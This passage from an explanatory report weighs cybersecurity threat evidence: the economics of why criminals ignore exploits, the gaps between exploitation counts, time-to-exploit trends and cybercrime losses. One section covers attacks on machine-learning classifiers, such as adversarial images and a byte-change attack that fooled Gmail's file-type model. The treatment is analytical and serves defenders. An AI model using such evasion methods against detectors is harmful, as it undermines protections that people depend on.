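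The best known attack has improved for 12 years, but no publicly known criminal campaign has used it. The attacker again needs code on the machine, then has to find out which bits flip in that memory module and get something valuable stored there. An ordinary flaw in the operating system can give the same control and works in much the same way on every unpatched machine.

### Cars and medical implants

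In 2010 and 2011 researchers at two American universities took control of a car, first through a socket inside it and then over its mobile phone connection. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep on a motorway while a journalist was driving it, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2019 the campaign group Consumer Watchdog warned that an attack on connected cars at rush hour could kill about 3,000 people.

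There is no well-known case of a criminal crashing a stranger's car this way. Thieves do attack cars electronically, because they can sell a stolen car. They relay the radio signal from a key inside the owner's house, or pull out a headlight to reach the car's wiring and send an unlock command. In the best-known case of someone disabling many cars remotely, the attacker used no exploit. In 2010 a man who had lost his job at a Texas car dealership used a colleague's password to log in to a system for immobilising the cars of buyers who missed payments, and disabled about 100 cars.

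Medical implants have a similar record. In 2008 researchers used radio signals from a few centimetres away to make a defibrillator deliver a shock, and in 2012 the hacker Barnaby Jack demonstrated a comparable attack from across a room. Dick Cheney's doctors had already turned off the wireless function of his implant in 2007, when he was US vice-president, because they feared such an attack. In late 2013 the security company IID predicted that somebody would commit the first murder through an internet-connected device by the end of 2014. Europol, the European Union's police agency, repeated the prediction in its 2014 threat assessment.

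This forecast failed. In 2017, when the US medical regulator approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers, it knew of no patient harmed through the flaws. Diabetics may have made the most use of a flaw in an implanted or worn device. Some sought out old insulin pumps with a known security hole because it let them control the pump with their own software.

### Inputs that fool machine learning

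A machine learning classifier gives each input a score, such as how likely an email is to be spam. The score's *gradient* describes how it would change if each part of the input changed slightly. An attacker who can compute the gradient can make many tiny changes that all push the score the same way. Since 2013 researchers have used this method to make image classifiers misclassify pictures that look unaltered to a person. In 2017 a team made a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting stickers on it.

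At a July 2022 seminar on machine learning security, people from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess". Some of the participants then looked for evidence with other researchers. In their position paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) concluded that attackers mostly use simple tactics against machine learning systems. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, and found no incident that involved gradients.

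Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. The vast majority were simply unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at a few of the rest and found low-effort tricks that phishers had used for decades.

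Fooling the model may also not be enough. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first few block mass attacks, including attempts to probe the system with repeated queries. Deep learning is mostly useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The spammer doesn't see the result immediately and may not know that a model was involved.

The third case was a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Academic researchers usually rate an attack by how many queries it needs, which favors the winners, but a criminal might well have preferred the third-placed team's method because it was ready sooner.

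Apruzzese and colleagues examined 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and 88 were about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave any cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, found that the six most studied attacks were all relevant to systems in use, but that researchers often assumed the attacker had information that real attackers would rarely have. In another industry survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), incidents involving machine learning were less common than ordinary security incidents.

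*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) still states that no real attacker is known to have used gradients against an intrusion detector. This adds little evidence, because the claim comes from the earlier work by Apruzzese and others.

An attack on a real system can still succeed. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack on the model that Gmail uses to identify file types before it scans them for malware. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file fooled the model about 90 percent of the time, and Google then deployed a defence. The paper also points out that an attacker could make random changes and keep the best ones, without computing a gradient. The title of Apruzzese's paper is therefore little comfort to a defender, since guessing can be enough to get past a model.

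### Why a better attack can lose money

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explains this pattern through the attacker's economics. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) argues that not every user can face an attacker who tries everything until something works, as security engineers traditionally assume. Even with two million criminals, each would have a thousand of the internet's two billion users to target, and most users who neglect basic precautions come to no harm.

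A criminal who wants money needs an average gain greater than the average cost. The average has to include failed attempts, and the cost has to include finding victims and turning access into cash. For a single target, this comes to

expected profit = chance of success × gain from a success − cost of the attempt

Herley mainly distinguishes attacks by how their total cost grows with the number of targets. In a *scalable* attack, such as a phishing email, doubling the number of targets adds very little cost. A non-scalable attack takes separate effort for each target, so doubling the number doubles the cost. He classes attacks that need physical closeness as non-scalable, because getting near a million people costs far more than getting near one.

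In an invented example, one criminal runs a script that tries common passwords on a million accounts, at a total cost of $2,000. Another has a clever method for reading secrets from a particular person's computer, but each attempt takes $50 of skilled work. An account is worth $10 on average to an attacker who gets into it.

| | Password guessing | Reading secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.1 percent | 90 percent |
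| Expected gain per target | $0.01 | $9 |
| Cost per target | $0.002 | $50 |
| Expected profit per target | $0.008 | −$41 |

The guesser makes $8,000 from a million accounts. The second criminal's attack is 900 times as likely to succeed, but it loses $41 per attempt and would still lose $40 if it always succeeded.

It could still pay against rich targets if the attacker could recognise them. Suppose one account in 1,000 is worth $5,000 and the rest are worth nothing. The second criminal breaks even if one target in 90 is rich, so he needs a clue that is about 11 times as common among rich account holders as among others. If only one account in 100,000 is rich, the clue has to be about 1,100 times as common. For attacks such as spying on a screen or keyboard from nearby, Herley guesses that one target in 100,000 might be worth the trouble. An attacker who needed one success in 20 would then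 need a clue 5,000 times as common among good targets as among others. By comparison, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives a more everyday example. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally let an attacker into their bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

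This explains fairly well why criminals ignore Rowhammer, which needs work on each type of machine, and attacks on implants, which need both a suitable victim and a way to get paid. It explains less well why they ignore Spectre in web browsers, which could in principle reach many people at once. Browser defences and the slow rate at which Spectre leaks data probably matter more there.

Herley also argued that turning access into money is harder than it looks. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords needs accomplices to pass the money on, and each is useful only once or twice. A network of infected computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. This part of the argument has held up less well, because ransomware, which Herley mentioned in a single sentence, solved much of the payment problem by making the victim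 send the money.

The success of ransomware gangs against large companies fits his earlier work. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), he wrote that putting effort into individual victims can be profitable if a few of them hold most of the value and attackers can see which ones. An attacker can easily look up a company's size and revenue, but not how much money a stranger has in the bank.

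### Why attackers keep using old exploits

Even scalable attacks take work before the first victim, because somebody has to build a reliable exploit. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) worked out how a sensible attacker would deal with this initial work. Once the exploit exists, keeping it running takes little effort, so the attacker can keep using it until patches have removed so many victims that a new exploit is worth building.

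Herley reports that criminals could buy access to infected computers for $100 to $180 per thousand. At $100, each machine is worth ten cents. If a new exploit costs $5,000 to build and reaches 20,000 machines that the old one cannot, it brings in $2,000, for a net loss of $3,000. After patches have closed the old hole on more machines, the new exploit might add 80,000 victims and make a profit of $3,000.

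In the model, the attacker waits as long as

C / (rN) > [δ / (λ + δ)] × (θ₂ − θ₁)

C is the cost of the new exploit, r the revenue per machine and N the number of machines. θ₁ is the share of machines open to the old exploits, and θ₂ the share open to the old exploits or the new one. λ is the rate at which owners patch, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The left side is the cost of the new exploit as a share of the most revenue it could bring in. The right side is the extra share of machines the new exploit opens, reduced because owners will patch some of them.

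If two flaws are in the same version of the same program, they expose the same machines, so a second exploit adds no victims and the attacker has no reason to build it. The model also predicts that mass attackers will prefer flaws that are easy to exploit and will be slow to switch to new exploits.

Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on records from the security company Symantec, extracted in July 2013. The records covered more than a million computers, each for up to about three years. The researchers took pairs of attacks on similar computers and checked whether the later attack used the same vulnerability as the earlier one. This gave them about 2.3 million observations.

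Two attacks close together in time usually exploited the same vulnerability. A new vulnerability became more common than the old one only when the attacks were about 800 days apart. Even at 1,000 days, about 20 percent of the pairs involved the same exploit. An earlier version of the paper, *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, estimated that a complete change took three to four years.

Attackers also rarely used two exploits for the same version of a program. The clearest exception, a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, still supported the theory. The published exploit for one was essentially a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, so the second took almost no extra work. The pattern was unclear for server software. The statistical model also explained only about a tenth of the variation in the number of machines attacked.

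The 800 days are hard to interpret because the records show attempts that Symantec's software detected, and a worm keeps attacking for years after its author has lost interest. The paper's examples include the flaws that the Sasser worm used in 2004 and the Conficker worm used from 2008. Some of the apparent reluctance to change exploits may therefore reflect old malware that nobody has cleaned up.

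Allodi and his co-authors also raise other possible explanations. Only a handful of people may be able to write good exploits, and they may be busy rather than unwilling. The researchers think this unlikely because several sellers compete in underground markets. Allodi (2018) had joined a leading Russian cybercrime market to observe that trade directly. Another possibility is that the suppliers of an attack's parts have trouble finding one another. In either case a new exploit would still arrive late, so a defender deciding what to patch first could reach much the same conclusion.

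The slow pace also doesn't apply to all criminals. According to the same paper, gangs that attack chip-and-PIN bank cards update their methods quickly.

### Other reasons for the silence

Both economic models leave out attackers whose reward is not money. Herley limits his argument to financial crime, and Allodi and his colleagues set aside groups that pick a few valuable targets. A government may spend millions on one victim, as Stuxnet's makers did, so an attack that no criminal would use can still be a reasonable choice for a spy. But even such operations often use easier methods. *Exploits Were Never the Point*, a pseudonymous newsletter by arunninghacker, reports that 35 percent of the cyber operations it examined succeeded without any software exploit. Practitioners overestimated how often attackers had used exploits by 14 to 55 percentage points.

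Secret use is harder to rule out. A program that reads memory through Spectre can run without leaving anything in the logs, and investigators who find a stolen password rarely learn how the thief got it. In machine learning, Apruzzese and colleagues concede that attackers may be computing gradients and that nobody can prove it yet, and they call for better forensic methods. The lack of reports is good evidence against mass criminal use, which would produce thousands of victims and samples for antivirus companies to find, but it is much weaker evidence against rare use, such as an intelligence service using an attack five times.

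Defences may also have stopped some of these attacks before criminals used them. Within days of Miller and Valasek's demonstration, the mobile network Sprint blocked the connection they had used, and the recall began the same week, so others had little time to copy the attack. After Spectre, browser makers made browsers' clocks less precise and put each website in its own process. If such measures explain the lack of known criminal use, it would be a mistake to conclude that the warnings were exaggerated or to remove the protections. But defences are probably only part of the explanation for Spectre, because researchers have repeatedly found ways around the protections since 2018, and no known criminal campaign followed those discoveries either.

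These attacks may not stay unused. Extortion by encryption took 17 years to become a serious crime, while Spectre is nearly nine years old and Rowhammer is 12. Criminals ignored attacks that reuse a program's own code until defenders blocked the simpler method. If passwords became much harder to steal by other means, some attackers might find it worth the effort to read them from memory.

If exploits cost less to build, the calculation would change more directly. Allodi and his colleagues note that the attacker who can exploit everything is a special case of their model, in which that cost is zero. The cost is already falling. In *Failure got cheap*, Vauda relays figures from April 2026, according to which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview built a working exploit chain for a known Linux flaw in about a day, for under $2,000.

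Cheaper engineering would affect some unused attacks more than others. Rowhammer needs tuning for each type of memory, and software that automated the tuning could make it scalable. Attacks on machine learning might benefit too. In a comment quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces many different attacks without an obvious signature, not computing the altered input. Cheaper engineering would make less difference to attacks on cars and implants, unless somebody also finds a way to get paid for them, perhaps by threatening to disable a manufacturer's whole fleet.

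## Exploitation and losses observed in the field

Attackers ignore most vulnerabilities and many working attacks. It is hard to establish how many vulnerabilities they do use, because the organisations that track this disagree about what to count.

### Between 127 and 12,000

Google's threat intelligence group counted 127 exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, as Greig (2026) reported in *Google*. The count includes only vulnerabilities that both became public and were exploited during the period. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, by contrast, reports activity against about 12,000 vulnerabilities every month. EPSS is a public model that learns from this activity to estimate the chance that somebody will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days.

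Most of the gap comes from old flaws, because Google counts flaws newly exploited in a year, while the EPSS figure covers flaws of any age that attackers try in a month. If criminals' software still tries a flaw from 2014 on every server it can reach, the sensors that feed EPSS will record it every month. Google would have counted it once, in 2014, or not at all. The sensors also pick up failed attempts, including those against servers that never had the flaw, and the fourth version of EPSS added data from malware and from alerts on individual computers.

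Other counts fall in between. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps the best-known list of exploited vulnerabilities, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. For the first half of 2026, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 82 entries on CISA's list and 239 on Flashpoint's own. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 for the same six months.

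VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploits, adds a flaw to its list when the first evidence of exploitation appears, however old the flaw is. It added 884 flaws in 2025, and 47.7 percent of them had CVE numbers from that year (VulnCheck, 2026). Those roughly 420 recent flaws are still more than three times Google's count. VulnCheck also draws on many outside organisations, 79 of which were the first to report at least one exploited flaw in the first half of 2026. The most prolific was Patchstack, which specialises in WordPress plugins. A list like this can therefore grow because another company has started reporting, even if attackers are not exploiting more flaws.

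### Disclosures doubled in 2026

*AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that researchers and vendors disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. The number rose because people were looking harder, many of them with AI, not because software became twice as faulty in seven months. Growth in computer use explains none of the increase, since the number of computers in the world hardly changed in that time.

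Exploitation also rose, but by less. Google counted an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month in 2026. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11, and much of that increase came from August alone, which had 22. Exploited flaws that already had a patch, called *n-days*, rose from two or three a month to about seven. Google's analysts think attackers may be using AI to compare patched and unpatched software and work out what the patch fixed.

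The count probably understates this rise, because attackers had twelve months within the year to attack a flaw that became public in January 2025, but only eight for one that became public in January 2026.

VulnCheck's figures are less alarming. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVEs fell from 2.7 percent in late 2023 to 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026. In those six months, the number of newly exploited flaws rose 10 percent from the previous half-year, while the number of new CVEs rose 45 percent. The ratio doesn't measure the chance that attackers will exploit a new flaw, because many of the exploited flaws are years old and attackers have not yet had time to exploit many of the new ones.

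Exploitation counts are easier to compare across years when every flaw has had the same amount of time to be attacked. About 200 of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026 came under attack within 31 days, and VulnCheck's comparable figures are 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. By this measure, early exploitation has stayed level while disclosures have risen sharply. However, Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* found that confirmed exploitation of new flaws with CVSS scores of 7 or more doubled, from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025.

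These results can all be correct. A third of VulnCheck's entries for early 2026 concern content management systems, mostly WordPress plugins, which matter little to a bank. Attackers may be exploiting more of the serious flaws in business software while the number of minor flaws they exploit stays about the same. None of the three sources supports the fear that exploitation doubles whenever disclosures do.

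### Flaws that AI found

VulnCheck identified 1,061 published vulnerabilities that researchers had found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, which is close to the rate for published vulnerabilities overall. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be from about 0.7 to 2.2 percent, and most of the 1,061 flaws were only months old. By mid-2026, Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from its own search. Only 126 of these had become published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one.

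AI-found flaws seem more serious on average. Google's analysts judged that 50 percent of them would let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26 percent of other flaws. Mascellino reports that the analysts attribute this difference to where researchers use AI agents, which is mostly on critical systems.

Defenders may have only days to respond once a flaw is disclosed. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven. Google still calls the confirmed exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator, not an established trend.

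### A time to exploit below zero

Mandiant, Google's security firm, publishes another widely quoted series, which measures the delay between a patch and the first known attack. The figures for 2018, 2024 and 2025 come from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026), and the others from its *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*.

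| Year | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 63 days |
| 2021 and 2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

A negative number means that attacks began before the patch existed. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, infers from the latest figure that this is now routine. But a few zero-days that spies used for months can pull an average below zero, and the result depends heavily on how the analyst treats zero-days.

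Mandiant appears to have changed that treatment for 2023, when it studied 138 flaws, 97 zero-days and 41 n-days. prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks* reports that the five-day average leaves out 15 extreme cases and that including them raises it to 47 days. CPO Magazine reports that attackers exploited 56 percent of the n-days within a month and that only two took longer than six months.

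These figures do not fit together if zero-days count as negative numbers. Put every n-day at the latest date it could have:

- 23 flaws at 30 days make 690 days.
- 16 flaws at 183 days make 2,928 days.
- 2 flaws at about 650 days (from the start of 2023 to the report in October 2024) make 1,300 days.

The total is about 4,900 days, or 36 days for each of the 138 flaws. The zero-days could only lower that average, so it cannot be 47. If prog.world has the number right, Mandiant must either have left out the zero-days or counted the days before a patch as positive. Neither method can produce a negative average, so the figures for 2024 and 2025 must come from a different method. The 63 days for 2018 could have come from any of these methods.

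The average also changes when the mix of attacks changes. Suppose that attackers always exploit zero-days 30 days before the patch and n-days 60 days after it. In 2025, about 76 percent of the flaws in Google's count were zero-days, so the average would be −9 days. In 2026, the zero-day share fell to 61 percent because attacks on patched flaws grew so much, and the average would rise to +5 days. Attackers would seem to have slowed down by two weeks, even though their speed for each type of flaw was the same and they exploited 70 percent more flaws a month.

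### The Zero Day Clock

The Zero Day Clock website shows the delay falling even more steeply, from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.6 days in 2026, and people have projected from its chart that the delay will shrink to a minute by 2028. Schneier, one of the site's prominent supporters, repeated the saying that attacks always get better in his statement for it, then added that "for the first time, the same is true for defense".

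In *Zero Day Clock*, the vulnerability historian Jericho likes the idea of the site of that name but thinks its chart reflects skewed data more than anything else. He found that the site defines time to exploit both as the time from CVE publication to confirmed exploitation and as the time from public disclosure to an exploit becoming available. The two can give very different results because researchers often publish exploits that nobody ever uses in an attack.

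The disclosure dates are also unreliable. A CVE entry does not record when a flaw first became public, and its CVE number may be assigned much later. CVE-1999-0145 describes a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that became public in 1983. Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw on March 1, criminals use it on March 10, and the CVE entry appears on March 20. Anyone who relies on the CVE date will record a zero-day attack ten days before disclosure, although the attack came nine days after disclosure.

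Jericho's third objection is that hardly anyone tracked exploitation systematically in 2018, before CISA's list or VulnCheck existed. Records of the early attacks are therefore later reconstructions. If nobody noticed an attack on a 2018 flaw until 2021, the flaw appears to have gone unexploited for three years.

The Zero Day Clock counted 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB, the commercial database Jericho works on, had 89. Jericho has an interest in defending his own product, but Google's independent count of 78 was close to VulnDB's. He concedes that he cannot prove how large the skew is without the Zero Day Clock's raw data. He also expects that AI could actually shorten the delay by making complex exploits quicker to write.

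### How a short watch creates a trend

Even with perfect dates, right-censoring would shorten the average observed delay for recent flaws, as it does for recent case histories.

Suppose that attackers never change their behaviour. Of the flaws they exploit, they attack 30 percent 20 days before disclosure, 40 percent 10 days after it, and 30 percent 700 days after it. Once all the attacks have happened, the average delay is

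0.3 × (−20) + 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 700 = 208 days

An analyst who has watched a newer group of flaws for only 90 days has not seen any of the late attacks. The average of the rest is

[0.3 × (−20) + 0.4 × 10] / 0.7 = about −3 days

On a chart, the delay would appear to fall from seven months to below zero, and the apparent share of zero-days would rise from 30 to 43 percent. The median delay would be 10 days in both groups, though in real data a short observation period can distort the median too.

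Attacks often begin long after a flaw becomes public. Of the 495 flaws VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 148 had been public for more than a year before the first evidence of exploitation, including 55 that had been public for more than four years.

VulnCheck's own headline figure, the median time from publication to known exploitation, fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. The figure includes late attacks on old flaws because VulnCheck groups flaws by the date of the attack. But a flood of new CVEs lowers the median even if attackers choose among flaws exactly as before, because more of the flaws available to them are young. Over the same period, the share of flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 percent.

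Even so, attackers used most of the flaws on Google's list before a patch existed, so faster patching alone could not have stopped the first attacks. Attacks on patched flaws also seem to have become quicker. CPO Magazine notes that in earlier years at least a quarter of exploited flaws took more than six months to come under attack, compared with two of the 41 n-days from 2023. Mandiant had tracked even the latest of those flaws for over nine months by the time it reported, so a short observation period cannot explain all of the change. But the fall from 63 days to −7 does not reliably measure how much faster attackers have become, and a trend line through those figures has little meaning.

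### Attacks that nobody noticed at the time

Every catalogue misses some attacks, especially early ones. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș of Symantec searched for missed attacks using the company's records of which program files had appeared on 11 million Windows computers, and when. They checked whether any malicious files that antivirus companies had since linked to particular vulnerabilities had been on those computers before the vulnerabilities became public.

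"Before We Knew It" (Bilge and Dumitraș, 2012) used data from 11 million machines to identify 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 not previously known to be zero-days. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and most reached only a few of the machines. After a flaw became public, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

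The method could not detect attacks that left no program file behind, such as a doctored document that ran code only in memory, so 18 is a minimum. The study also shows why the date an attack is discovered may not indicate when it does the most harm. A spy may use a flaw on a few dozen people for a year before the vendor announces it, and thousands of criminals may then use it within a week.

RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined 207 exploits that a private group had built between 2002 and 2016, mostly for flaws that were secret at the time. Nearly 40 percent of the flaws were still secret when the study appeared, so their full lifespans were unknown. Ablon and Bogart accounted for this with survival analysis, which counts a flaw that has stayed secret for five years so far as lasting at least five years.

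Exploits and their flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years after the group first found the flaws. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. The median time to build a working exploit was 22 days. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in the collection.

These figures come from one unusually skilled group, and other data suggest that people rediscover flaws more often. Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris studied over 4,300 vulnerabilities in *Taking Stock* (2017) and found that 15 to 20 percent had at least two independent discoverers within a year. They looked mainly at bugs in browsers and phones, which many people were examining, while RAND's group presumably preferred flaws that others would miss.

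RAND's 6.9 years and Symantec's 312 days measure different things, because an exploit can sit unused in a collection for years. Together, the studies make it likely that yearly counts of zero-days are too low and that some of the change from year to year reflects better detection. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, count 100 zero-days for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025, and warn that the numbers may change as past incidents are discovered. Google's earlier count for 2023 was 97. The yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 for about five years while the amount of software in the world has kept growing, so the number of detected zero-days per program has probably fallen.

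### Losses reported to the FBI

Counts of exploited flaws are a poor measure of harm, since the effect of a single flaw can range from a minor nuisance for one blogger to ruin for thousands of companies. The best-known loss figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, to which victims reported losses of $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025.

Growth in computer use explains very little of this rise in reported losses. Almost all American adults were already online in 2022, and the population grew by only about 2 percent in those three years. Prices rose by about 10 percent, but even after adjusting for inflation, reported losses per person rose by roughly 80 percent. Growth in the number of complaints also explains little of the rise. Between 2022 and 2024, complaints rose by 7 percent while losses rose by 61 percent, so the average reported loss went from about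 $12,900 to $19,300.

But the increase is poor evidence that technical attacks improved. In 2024 the FBI attributed about 83 percent of losses to fraud, such as fake investment schemes, in which victims send the money willingly. Reported ransomware losses were about $12 million of that year's $16.6 billion total. The ransomware figure is far too low, because it leaves out lost business and many companies never report attacks to the FBI, but even a hundred times that amount would be a small part of the total. The doubling mostly shows that criminals have become better at deceiving people or have found richer victims.

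### What cybercrime costs a citizen

Ross Anderson and colleagues (2012) built an estimate from separate sources in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, after a report for the British government had put the national cost at £27 billion a year. They kept criminals' earnings apart from victims' losses and from the cost of defences, and they divided crimes by how much computers had changed them:

- Old crimes that now happen to involve a computer, such as tax fraud, cost each citizen a few hundred pounds a year.
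- Crimes that computers had transformed, such as payment card fraud, cost a few tens of pounds.
- Crimes that exist only because of computers, such as fake antivirus software, cost only tens of pence in direct losses.

For the purely digital crimes, defences and other indirect costs far exceeded what the criminals earned. In 2010 the world probably spent more than a billion dollars blocking spam, hundreds of times what the network behind a third of that spam earned.

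In *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), Anderson and colleagues repeated their first study and found much the same pattern. Smartphones had replaced PCs for many purposes and about half of all property crime was now online, but the cost per citizen of each type of crime was still of the same order. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value since the first study but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments, because people were paying for much more electronically.

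The two studies are rough, giving many of their numbers as orders of magnitude, and they predate the largest ransomware payments. Their method is still the right one for measuring a trend, because it divides losses by the activity that exposes people to them. If investment fraud losses in the FBI's figures rose faster than the amount of money people invest online, the risk per dollar invested increased. Comparing losses with the number of internet users, as above, only approximates this.

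### Breaches and the size of the largest one

Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest (2015) analysed more than 2,200 US data breaches that had become public since 2005 in *Hype and Heavy Tails*, and found no increase over the decade in either the number of breaches or their typical size. Newspapers, by contrast, tend to report each record-breaking breach as a sign that breaches are getting bigger.

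The largest breach on record kept getting larger because breach sizes are extremely uneven. The sizes roughly follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size forms a bell curve. Most breaches expose the data of a few thousand people, and a very few expose the data of tens of millions. If one breach a day is drawn from a fixed distribution like this, the largest so far will keep rising for years. Yearly totals are also misleading, because one enormous breach can exceed all the others combined.

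Companies stored far more personal data in 2015 than in 2005, so if the number and typical size of breaches stayed level, the risk to any single record probably fell. The data include only disclosed breaches, and disclosure laws spread during that decade. The new laws would tend to raise the count, which makes the lack of an increase more convincing. The study ended before ransomware became a large business.

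The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) covers data up to 2024 and suggests the opposite. The median loss per incident rose from about $190,000 in 2008 to almost $3 million, which is the fifteenfold rise that Healey and Jain cite. Adjusted for inflation, the rise is still more than tenfold. Cyentia also estimated that a company's chance of a significant incident in a given year had nearly quadrupled.

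That chance is a rate per company, so growth in the number of companies cannot explain its increase. But each company depends on computers far more than it did in 2008, when a factory might have kept running for a week without its servers, so some of the rise in losses may come from that dependence and not from better attacks. Reporting also affects the data, because companies have to disclose more incidents than they used to and may put a figure only on the expensive ones. Still, a tenfold increase is hard to attribute entirely to reporting. Ransomware is a plausible cause, since it turned many companies that had nothing worth stealing into profitable targets.

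### Quicker detection

Mandiant's median time to detect an intruder fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). The median describes a typical intrusion, so it needs no correction for the number of computers. Networks have grown larger and harder to watch since 2015, so the improvement, if real, is more impressive.

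Part of the fall in median dwell time, the time an attacker goes undetected, is due to ransomware gangs announcing themselves to get paid rather than to defenders' work. Help Net Security's *Global attacker median dwell time continues to fall* (2024) links the 2023 drop to a larger share of ransomware cases. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that the attackers told the victim in 44 percent of ransomware cases in 2025.

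Ransom notes cannot explain most of the fall in the median, because attackers informed the victim in only 14 percent of all cases. Even if those cases had the shortest times, leaving them out would only raise the median to the current 57th percentile. A change in the type of intruder could explain more. In 2025 the median for espionage cases was still 122 days, not far below the 146 days for all cases in 2015. If most of Mandiant's clients in 2015 were victims of spies, defenders may have improved against spies by much less than the overall median fell. More espionage cases and more North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities, pushed the median up in 2025.

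Faster detection helps only if it comes before the attacker has finished. A gang that needs three days to copy a company's files will be done long before it is detected on day 14. Kutscher reports that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and handing its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

### The price of an exploit

If defences make attacks harder, exploits should become more expensive, and phone exploits have. In 2012 the journalist Andy Greenberg published a price list in *Forbes* that put a secret iPhone exploit at $100,000 to $250,000. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense was offering $5 million to $7 million for one. The upper figure rose about twentyfold after adjusting for inflation.

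These are advertised offers, and nobody outside the trade knows how many sales were made at these prices. Higher prices can also come from greater demand. The number of iPhones in use grew several times over in those years, and a phone now holds far more information about its owner, so governments may be willing to pay more to get into one.

The number of exploits in use helps show whether demand or better defences raised the price. Attackers should be using more exploits if demand alone raised it, but fewer, or more flaws per attack, if defences made exploits harder to build. Charrier and colleagues found that browsers accounted for less than 10 percent of the zero-days of 2025, a far smaller share than in 2021 and 2022. They think this indicates that browser makers' defences are working, though they add that attackers may also have become better at hiding. On phones, several attacks in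 2025 had to combine three or more flaws. This suggests that defences account for at least part of the higher price.

The number of zero-days counted for phones rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025, partly because attack chains are longer and a single attack now uses more zero-days.

The makers of less hardened products have not made attacks harder in the same way. Business software and equipment accounted for 43 of the 90 zero-days in 2025, the highest number and share so far. About half of those were in security and networking products. Many had simple causes, such as failure to check user input, and attackers can often exploit such flaws without the long chain of exploits that a modern phone requires.

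## Statistical models that predict which vulnerabilities will be exploited

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which companies fixed only about 15 percent of their open vulnerabilities in an average month. That would be enough if they knew which flaws attackers would use. Researchers have trained statistical models to predict this since at least 2010.

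### Coverage, efficiency and effort

Any rule for choosing what to patch can be judged by three numbers:

- *Coverage*, which statisticians call recall, is the share of exploited flaws that the rule flags.
- *Efficiency*, or precision, is the share of flagged flaws that attackers exploit.
- *Effort* is the share of all flaws that the rule flags.

Suppose there are 10,000 flaws and attackers exploit 500 of them. One rule flags every flaw above a certain severity, and another flags those a model rates as likely to be attacked.

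| | Severity rule | Prediction rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws flagged | 4,000 | 375 |
| Exploited flaws caught | 250 | 300 |
| Coverage | 250 / 500 = 50% | 300 / 500 = 60% |
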